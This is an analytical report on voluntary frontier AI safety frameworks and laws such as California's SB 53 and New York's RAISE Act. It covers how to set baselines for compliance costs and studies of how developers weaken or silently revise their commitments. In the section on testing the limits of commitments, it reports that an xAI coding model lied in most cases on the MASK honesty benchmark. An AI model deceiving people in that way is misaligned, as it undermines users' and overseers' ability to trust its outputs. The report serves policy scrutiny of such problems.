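# Weakening voluntary AI safety commitments and the cost of making them law

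## Voluntary safety commitments and the claim that they will weaken

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about safety work that no law requires and the developer can change. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, add protections where the tests find any, and publish the results. Legislators have begun to turn parts of these promises into mandates, or legal duties to do safety work or disclose it.

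People disagree about whether such a mandate burdens the companies. Supporters of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law of this kind, argued in 2025 that it required little that was new. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all large developers compete on equal terms. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, likewise judged that much of the law covers practices that major companies "already claim to follow". In the statute itself, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word in their *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)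 Act*.

However, "claim to follow" is weaker than "follow", and both legislatures added that some developers disclose too little or do so inconsistently. Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, noted that most of the companies already shared their safety policies and model reports, "albeit inconsistently". Requiring consistent disclosure would therefore add some compliance costs from the first day, and opponents expected much higher ones. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards", as Semafor reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. According to IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the group also warned of "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship, while OpenAI and Meta did not publicly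 oppose the bill.

A different argument is that developers do this safety work voluntarily today, but competition will give them reasons to do less of it. A law would take away their freedom to cut back later, and they would miss that freedom more as competition intensified.

### What developers promise

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks focus on a few severe dangers, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that can act or do AI research on their own.

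Frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, describes them as "if-then commitments". If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer applies certain protections. The capability threshold specifies in advance what a model would have to be able to do before it posed a severe risk. The protections are called safeguards. Some guard the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that anyone would need to steal to run a copy. Others limit what users can get out of the model once it is on the market, for instance through filters, monitoring and customer identity checks.

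OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and OpenAI measures the help against what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to apply security controls during development and to hold back release until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or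 not it plans a release.

Voluntary commitments have affected real releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had dangerous biological capabilities, and released them with additional safeguards. But the commitments use terms like "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which leave much to the company's judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54% on the paper's scale, three times the median.

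Developers publish the test results in a system card or model card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. These cards are the main evidence of the safety work developers actually do, as distinct from what they have promised, but the evidence is thin. According to Bengio and colleagues, few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists. The statement that companies "already do" what a law would require therefore rests largely on the companies' own reports.

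### From the White House to twelve frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises on 21 July 2023, when they agreed to the eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Other pledges were broader, such as one to research the risks AI poses to society. The companies set no capability thresholds and did not commit to any particular response if a test went badly.

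Anthropic published the first safety framework two months later, and in 2024 governments asked the rest of the industry to follow. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories could still change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they publicly explained why. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

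By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve covered deployment safeguards, but only nine stated conditions under which the company would halt a release, and only eight stated conditions for halting development. The remaining eight signatories had missed the Seoul deadline or met it only loosely. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six with no framework (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

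Five of the leading developers have since issued fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Some of the improvement may be preparation for the law, which makes it harder to tell what companies do voluntarily.

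California, New York and the European Union now require parts of what the companies had promised. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report with each new frontier model, but they still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal for developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise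 Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws. In Europe, the AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and a 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet them.

### The argument in five premises

Weakening, in what follows, is any change that makes a commitment narrower, later, more conditional or less binding, or that removes it. The claim that commitments will weaken, and that a mandate therefore costs more than it appears to, rests on five premises:

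1. The cost of a mandate to a developer is the cost of what it requires beyond what the developer would otherwise do.
2. Without a mandate, developers are free to do less safety work than they do now.
3. Competition will lead them to do less.
4. A mandate therefore takes away something valuable, the option to cut: a developer's freedom to reduce safety work later if that becomes worthwhile.
5. The option to cut is worth more as the race intensifies, that is, as a developer gains more by releasing sooner than its rivals and loses more by releasing later.

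Suppose a developer spends eight weeks testing each model, and a new law requires eight weeks. The developer doesn't have to change anything when the law takes effect, so it loses nothing at first. A year later, a rival is about to launch a comparable product, and the developer loses customers with every week of delay. Without the law, it could have cut testing to three weeks. The extra five weeks are a cost of the law, and nobody could have found that cost by looking at what the developer was doing when the law passed.

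The easiest of the five premises to document is that developers are free to do less. All twelve frameworks that METR compared contain provisions for updating them, and developers use these provisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them from 2026. A new version can be stricter, looser, or only better worded, so the count shows that a developer can rewrite its promises but not whether the new ones are weaker.

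The argument depends mostly on the prediction about competition, which is much harder to establish. Rivalry is only one of the pressures on a developer. Brookings, for instance, expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal requirements in procurement and fundraising, and a company whose customers and investors ask for these documents has a commercial reason to keep producing them. Whether a mandate prevents developers from cutting safety work also depends on what it covers. A developer required only to disclose its testing can still test less if it is willing to do so publicly.

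Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the prediction that voluntary commitments will weaken to argue for SB 53. Endorsing the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. It warned that without the law, labs with increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic put this more firmly, writing that because of the law, the commitments that responsible labs already keep "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

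Both statements argue for the law on the grounds that developers are free to do less and that competition gives them a motive. Neither cites a developer that had cut back. Anthropic is well placed to know the pressures on a company like itself, but it also had an interest in the outcome. A developer that means to keep testing is better off when its rivals have to disclose their testing too, and the September post praised the bill for "creating a level playing field". Under SB 53 a developer may still rewrite its framework, but not "quietly", because it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

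Anthropic's description of the bill as a formality is consistent with its warning about competition only if the description applies to the present and the warning to the future. If developers would otherwise cut their safety work, a law that prevents this deprives them of whatever they would have gained by cutting it. Anthropic regards that restriction as the purpose of the law. An opponent can accept the same premises and conclude that the law is more burdensome than it looks. Legislators who vote for a bill because it merely writes down current practice are considering only today's burden, which grows in a close race, when a developer would most want its freedom back. The five premises don't settle this disagreement, because they concern only what the developer loses. Whether the loss is worth imposing depends on how much the public is protected by the safety work that competition would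 otherwise have removed.

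## The baseline against which a mandate's cost is measured

Under the first of the five premises, a mandate's cost includes only what it requires beyond the baseline, which is what developers would do without the mandate. The baseline is a forecast, because once a law applies, nobody can observe the same developer operating without it. Two analysts can agree on every duty in a bill and the price of each, yet disagree severalfold about the total because they disagree about what developers would do if the bill failed.

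Government economists normally measure a mandate's cost against what would happen without it. People who call a mandate cheap because companies already do the work rely on the same premise, but they usually take today's practice as the baseline. Official guidance allows that only if today's practice is also the best forecast of what companies would do without the mandate.

### Official guidance on baselines

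American agencies follow Circular A-4, the instructions on cost-benefit analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and rewrote it in 2023. In February 2025 it rescinded the new version and reinstated the old one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The change makes little difference here, because the 2003 circular and the draft of its replacement both used a "no-action" baseline and much the same factors (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

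"No action" means that the government does not act, though companies and consumers may still change what they do. The US Environmental Protection Agency defines the baseline for its analysts as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation" (EPA 2017). It adds that "the economy will change even in the absence of regulation", and asks for assumptions about technology, consumer preferences and how far an industry complies with existing rules. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, lists similar factors from the 2003 circular, beginning with the evolution of the market. Competition between AI developers is part of that evolution.

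The British and European manuals take a similar approach. Under the UK Treasury's Green Book, officials compare each option with "business as usual", in which current arrangements continue as if the government had not acted. Companies can still change what they do under those arrangements. Under the European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, officials describe how a problem would develop without new EU action. They also split the cost of a reporting duty into work companies would do anyway and work they do only because of the law, and attribute only the second part to the law. Officials therefore have to know what companies would do without the law, and a survey of current practice is enough only if that practice is not about to change.

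Under the 2003 circular, an analyst may still use a fixed baseline, one that assumes today's practice continues, but has to defend that assumption as a forecast. Agencies often don't defend their baselines. The Mercatus Center graded the baselines behind 72 rules and found that four were unclear or missing and another 15 were asserted without analysis or evidence.

OMB's circular binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which state legislatures passed. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covered costs to public bodies, such as the cost of enforcement by the Labor Commissioner and the possible cost to the University of California of running a public computing cluster.

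### A four-year example

A projected baseline, unlike a fixed one, forecasts how practice would change without the mandate. Either kind goes into the same formula:

marginal cost in year *t* = max(0, cost of required work − cost of work done anyway in year *t*)

The "max" stops the result from falling below zero. A developer that already does more than the law requires pays nothing extra, but it doesn't save anything either.

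Suppose the required work costs 100 a year and a developer currently spends 90 a year on it. The table shows the mandate's cost over four years if, without the mandate, the developer's spending would stay level, fall by 20% a year or rise by 20% a year.

| Unregulated practice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level: practice | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | |
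| Cost of mandate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Falls 20% a year: practice | 90 | 72 | 57.6 | 46.1 | |
| Cost of mandate | 10 | 28 | 42.4 | 53.9 | about 134 |
| Rises 20% a year: practice | 90 | 108 | 129.6 | 155.5 | |
| Cost of mandate | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The mandate costs the same in all three cases in the year the law takes effect, so an analyst who looks only at that year can't tell them apart. By the fourth year, the mandate costs 53.9 in one case and nothing in another.

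The total is this sensitive because the cost is a small difference between two large numbers. At the start, a 1% fall in practice, from 90 to 89.1, raises the annual cost by 9%, from 10 to 10.9. Even if practice fell by only 5% a year, the four-year total would be 66 instead of 40. The closer current practice is to what the law requires, the cheaper the law looks, and the more a change in the forecast alters its cost in percentage terms. This is a problem for the argument that a mandate is cheap because companies already do nearly all of the work.

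The analyst also has to apply the formula to each duty separately, because extra spending on one duty does not offset a shortfall in another. Suppose a law requires 80 of testing and 20 of incident reporting, and a developer already spends 120 on testing and nothing on reporting. Its total is above 100, but the law still costs it 20. Some of the cost of SB 53 is new on any baseline, because the law itself set up the channels for certain duties and no developer could have performed them beforehand. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

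A mandate's cost also differs between developers. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, wrote that SB 53 formalises what "a few frontier developers" such as Anthropic already do and compels disclosure from others. Tran gave xAI as an example of a company criticised for opaque testing. If a mandate requires work that costs 100, and one developer already spends 150 on it while another spends 50, the average is 100. A calculation based on that average would show no added cost, but the second developer would have to spend another 50.

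The example makes two simplifications that matter for real laws. First, it holds the required work at 100. If a law let developers lower their own standards, the requirement could fall along with practice, and the gap between them would stay small. Second, the example counts only money. For a developer in a close race, much of the burden may be delay, and the freedom to avoid delay can be valuable even if the developer never uses it.

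### Costs and benefits share the baseline

The gap between required work and unregulated practice is both the mandate's cost to the developer and the safety work it adds. In the example, a falling baseline raises the developer's cost from 40 to 134, and the public gets 134 worth of extra safety work instead of 40.

To compare the two sides, suppose that every 1 spent on extra safety work prevents 3 worth of harm. The 3 is invented. On the fixed baseline the benefits are 120, and on the falling one they are about 403. Analysts can combine these numbers in four ways, with the following net benefits:

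| | Benefits on fixed baseline (120) | Benefits on falling baseline (403) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs on fixed baseline (40) | 80 | 363 |
| Costs on falling baseline (134) | −14 | 269 |

Only 80 and 269 are valid results. A supporter who counts costs against today's practice and benefits against a future decline gets 363, which exaggerates the case for the law. An opponent who does the reverse gets −14 and rejects a law worth having on either baseline. The 2003 circular rules out both combinations because it requires agencies to measure costs and benefits against the same baseline.

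In this example, the choice of baseline changes the size of the net benefit but not whether it is positive. If each 1 spent on safety work prevented only 0.5 worth of harm, the law would produce a net loss of 20 on the fixed baseline and 67 on the falling one. A prediction that developers will cut their safety work is therefore not an argument for or against a mandate until somebody estimates what the lost work would have achieved.

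In practice, the value of safety work is unlikely to be constant. If developers cut their least useful tests first, each further cut removes something more important, so a steep decline in safety work strengthens the case for the law. If the law instead makes developers spend money on paperwork that protects nobody, the extra 134 adds little safety. The developer's loss can also exceed society's, because when a customer leaves a slow developer for a faster rival, the rival gains the sale.

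Supporters of both state laws have mixed the two baselines, or come close to it. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said in a single sentence that it "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing and that it would ensure no company had an economic incentive to "cut corners or abandon its safety plan". He was measuring the law's cost against current practice, but its benefit against a future in which some companies give up their plans. Anthropic makes the same two claims together in its letter, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the hearing on the bill.

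Bores's position would be consistent if most developers would keep up their safety work without a mandate and a few would not. The mandate would then cost most developers very little. Nearly all of its cost would fall on the few that would otherwise have stopped, and nearly all of its benefit would come from them too. Brookings came closer to this view when it described SB 53 as "leveling the playing field rather than creating entirely new duties".

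### Other laws as the baseline

Some supporters have compared SB 53 with other legislation instead of with voluntary practice. *SB 53 FAQs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum while the bill was pending, argued that a company already complying with New York's RAISE Act and a similar Michigan bill would face a "minimal" marginal cost. Neither was in force at the time. The reasoning holds if a company is already complying with such laws, and official guidance tells analysts to take account of other governments' rules. But the argument doesn't establish what SB 53 costs a company that is subject to no such law.

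The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". California's SB 53 took effect first, so an analyst estimating the cost of the RAISE Act should include SB 53 in the baseline. Much of the work the RAISE Act requires is then already compulsory, and the act adds little cost.

Adding up such results understates the total cost. Suppose two states each require the same 100 of work and unregulated practice has fallen to 46. Each law costs nothing extra if the other is already in force, but together they cost the developer 54 a year. A legislature that passes the second of two similar laws can correctly say it adds little cost, but it can't claim credit for the safety work that the first law already secured. If Congress overrode the Californian law and left New York's in place, New York's law would account for both the cost and the benefit.

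Federal agencies face a version of this problem when they write rules to carry out a statute. OMB sometimes lets them use a "post-statutory" baseline, which takes the statute as given and counts only what the agency adds at its own discretion. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, both versions of the circular include this option. It is a reasonable way to judge the agency's choices but a poor way to judge the statute, because it leaves out the statute's own effects.

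### Published estimates

The Future Society, a nonprofit that was then arguing for binding requirements, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023. The analysis is a detailed costing of European rules for general-purpose AI models, based on Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, so it predates the Code of Practice that developers now use. It estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The percentage is lowest for the largest models because the investment grows much faster than the cost of compliance. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, it estimated an investment of €457 million and a compliance cost of 0.22%, or about €1 million.

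The Future Society's estimate uses a fixed baseline. It counts five additional staff for at least three months of internal evaluation, plus an external evaluation, documentation and quality management. It leaves out the testing that developers already did, on the grounds that they did it regardless of the law. If competition led them to stop, that testing would become part of the law's cost. The memo doesn't estimate how much that testing costs, so converting the result to a projected baseline would require new data.

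As a rough bound, suppose the existing work cost ten times as much as the additional work, and that GPT-4's developer would have abandoned all of it without the law. The law's cost would then be eleven times the estimate, or about 2.4% of the investment, which is still a modest share.

Delay could matter as much, but the memo's estimate includes salaries and fees, not lost time. If the extra evaluation delayed a €457 million model by a month, and the developer paid 10% a year for its capital, the delay would cost about €3.8 million, not counting lost sales. This is almost four times The Future Society's estimate of the whole compliance cost.

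DeepLearning.AI reported in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* that the EU Code of Practice gives no cost, only a statement that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Oxford researchers, provides part of what a cost estimate would need. It compares each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies already did or had promised to do. It gives no prices, and its baseline includes promises as well as practice.

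Larger estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are for AI systems, such as a company's recruitment tool, and not for the general-purpose models that the Code covers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. These estimates don't show what the Code costs a frontier developer on any baseline.

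In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At that point, the bill still required independent audits.

Rinehart states no baseline, so the hours could cover everything the bill requires or only what it adds to current practice. The second is more plausible because The Future Society's five additional evaluators alone would work about 2,500 hours on a single model. If so, the figures mostly cover paperwork on top of existing tests, and they would be far too low for a developer that had stopped testing. Rinehart treated the wide range as evidence that the law's costs were unpredictable, and had earlier called compliance estimates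 "notoriously unreliable" in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*. Some of the range may come from how the question was asked, since different language models could have assumed different baselines.

The main documents in the debate over SB 53 discuss developers' costs but don't estimate the total. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the quarterly summaries, the 15-day deadline and a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error". They did not estimate what compliance would cost. By then, legislators had already removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, so some earlier objections no longer applied.

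None of these estimates uses a projected baseline, so none measures what a mandate would cost if competition weakened voluntary practice. Later studies will also struggle to measure this. EPA (2024) notes that retrospective studies of its own rules are relatively rare, and lists "how to form a reasonable counterfactual" among their difficulties. Developers may have begun preparing for the AI laws before those laws applied, so the best evidence of what they do voluntarily comes from the years before legislation was likely, and from promises that the new laws still leave them free to change.

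## What counts as a weakened commitment, and how often it happens

Critics who accuse AI developers of eroding their safety commitments may mean that a developer rewrote a promise, kept it late or broke it, did less safety work than before, corrected a promise after learning it was a poor one, or moved it to another document. Only doing less safety work directly raises the cost of a mandate, because it lowers the baseline from which that cost is measured. The other changes are at most evidence of how much safety work the developer will do in future.

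### Five changes and their effect on the baseline

The developer in the earlier example tests each model for eight weeks. Here we assume that its safety framework promises eight weeks and that a proposed law would require the same. The table shows how much testing the law would add after each change.

| Change | What the developer does | Weeks of testing | Weeks the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten promise | Promises five weeks but still tests for eight | 8 | 0 |
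| Late or broken promise | Releases the model after five weeks and finishes the tests afterwards | 8 | 0 |
| Reduced practice | Tests for five weeks and stops | 5 | 3 |
| Corrected promise | Replaces a test that measured the wrong thing with a better one of the same length | 8 | 0 |
| Moved promise | Deletes the promise from its framework and repeats it in another document | 8 | 0 |

When the developer tests late, the law delays the release by three weeks without adding any testing. The delay may cost more than the tests.

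Real cases often fit more than one row. A developer that breaks a promise by dropping tests it used to run has also reduced its practice. If it never ran those tests, its practice was always below its promise, and an analyst who relied on the promise set the baseline too high. A correction can also reduce practice, as when a developer drops a useless test. A law that still required that test would then add to the developer's costs without protecting anyone.

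In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts cases differently, by whether a company evades, ignores or changes its rules. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The clearest example of ignoring the rules is xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that critics believed its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

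Neither case shows that a company did less testing than before. xAI broke a promise about the release, but the honesty test had taken place. Gallagher's examples are good evidence that promises don't reliably constrain companies, which is a reason to distrust any baseline that relies on promises. They are weaker evidence that companies are doing less safety work.

A promise moved to another document is easy to mistake for a deleted one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, found that Anthropic had removed its promises on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept them only in its Frontier Compliance Framework. The promises also became vaguer. In the old text, Anthropic expected a sampling-based audit of security controls and tests by well-known outside experts, while in the new one it commits to regular tests and independent reviews.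 However, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, so the state can enforce the new promises even though they are vaguer.

The hardest distinction to make is between correcting a commitment and retreating from it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". These positions are compatible, because Anthropic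 may have had the right to make the change even if people who planned around the old promise lost something.

A developer's reason for revising a commitment matters more for predicting what it will do than whether it had the right to revise it. The most likely reason to remove a promise is that the developer expects to do less later and doesn't want to break its word. But SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published framework, so a cautious legal department may delete specific promises even if the engineers plan to carry on as before.

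### Zhu's count of revised promises

Zhu's study is the most systematic attempt to measure how commitments change. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers that have published a framework, and anything each developer had written about its revisions. Five of the twelve have never issued a second labelled version, so the results describe seven companies. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in detail, which yielded 710 commitments to classify.

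A commitment, in the study, is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and classed it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A commitment with no earlier counterpart counted as added. Rewording alone didn't count as a change. A change was material only if it altered at least one of six things:

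- what the promise covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how firm the obligation is
- what the developer discloses
- what follows from a test result

Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and later changed this to at least every twelve months, which Zhu classed as weakened. Zhu treated dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" as material, but not dropping one from a list of examples. If a revision made a promise stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

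Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a promise. Excluding the 54 changes affected by the rule on mixed changes lowers the share only to 70%, and excluding relocated promises does not change the share. Weakening was more common than strengthening in nine of the twelve revisions, and the overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is excluded.

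Developers weakened, removed or relocated 43% of the about 537 commitments in the older versions, strengthened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged, so they did not weaken three quarters of their promises. These figures are per revision, and the time between versions ranged from ten days to two years, so they don't give an annual rate of decline like the 20% in the earlier cost example.

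The 75% also leaves out 173 promises that developers added. The next table combines Zhu's results by company. (Its total for changes to existing promises is 307, one more than the figure in Zhu's text.)

| Developer | Revisions compared | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
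| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 12 | 230 | 77 | 173 |

In total, 250 promises were strengthened or added and 230 were weakened, so the count alone shows no net decline. But this result depends on one document, Meta's 2026 revision. Without it, the count would be 180 strengthened or added and 219 weakened.

Weakened promises outnumbered strengthened and added ones only at Anthropic and OpenAI. At the other five companies, strengthened and added promises equalled or outnumbered weakened ones. If the companies' practices changed in the same way as their promises, a mandate would become more expensive for Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, and, if anything, cheaper for the rest.

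Counting commitments also gives each one equal weight. Meta's revision added 57 commitments, but it also replaced a promise not to release a high-risk model with a promise to release it only with mitigations. That replacement could matter more or less than all 57 additions, depending on how Meta applies it. Estimating a mandate's cost requires weighting the promises by how much protection they offer and how much they cost to keep, and nobody has done either.

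The study offers some evidence on whether legal liability, rather than competition, is driving the revisions. If developers were weakening their commitments because of SB 53, the share of weakening changes should have risen around when the law took effect in January 2026. It was 78% in the six revisions before that date and 72% in the six after it. Developers could see the law coming, so this isn't a clean test. Some changes do have a regulatory explanation. Microsoft attributed its move from six to twelve months to "regulatory obligations", and the European Code of Practice asks for a review at least every twelve months.

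### Changes that developers do not announce

Zhu mainly examines how much an outsider could learn about these changes from the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. This covers eight of the twelve revisions, because xAI published no account of its four. Zhu classed a change as announced if the account made clear that the promise had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the promise, or the group of promises it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. All other changes were classed as silent. Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting" how often the company reviewed its framework but not that reviews would become less frequent, so Zhu classed that change as partially announced.

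Across the eight revisions, developers announced 140 of 392 material changes, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The silent share is 64% on Zhu's strict measure, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 30% on the lenient measure, which does not. These shares depend partly on how finely one divides a document. They fall to 49% and 20% when changes are counted by section instead of by promise.

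Longer accounts were not more complete. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on its February 2026 revision, yet it did not announce 27 of the 86 material changes and only partially announced another 31. Anthropic also published the best accounts in the sample, releasing redlines, or marked-up copies, for five other revisions. Zhu left these out of the pooled figures because a redline shows every edit.

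Developers disclosed weakened promises less fully than strengthened ones. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened promises went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones, and weakened promises went unannounced more often in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakened promise as a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how it had changed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but suggests that changelog writers may simply be most enthusiastic about the new measures they have introduced.

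Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that equal the most capable ones without exceeding them.

These findings are relevant to Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning commitments "quietly". The law requires a justification, but the justification need not list each changed promise, though Zhu would like it to. Among revisions for which developers had published an account, the strict silent share was 60% in the three made before the law took effect and 67% in the five made after.

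### How reliable the counts are

Zhu was the only person who classified the promises. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu decided the doubtful cases, and further Claude runs checked the results. Zhu also wrote the classification rules and held the hypothesis that the study tested. Anthropic makes Claude, and its revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakened promises, so using Claude to classify them is awkward even without any sign of bias.

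Claims about promises becoming weaker are more reliable than claims about how many of the changes were completely silent. Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty items and agreed closely with Zhu on whether a promise had become weaker or stronger, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure was especially unstable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure only moved from 67% to 64%.

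Zhu studied documents rather than developers' practices, which is the study's most important limit for a cost estimate. The study excludes model cards and system cards. A developer could have weakened half its promises while running the same tests as before, and Zhu's method would not detect that the testing was unchanged.

### Framework quality and unexplained changes

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, measures how good a framework is at one moment, not how it has changed. The researchers scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The two highest scorers, which had made the most demanding promises and so had the most to weaken, are also the two companies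 where Zhu found more weakened promises than new and stronger ones.

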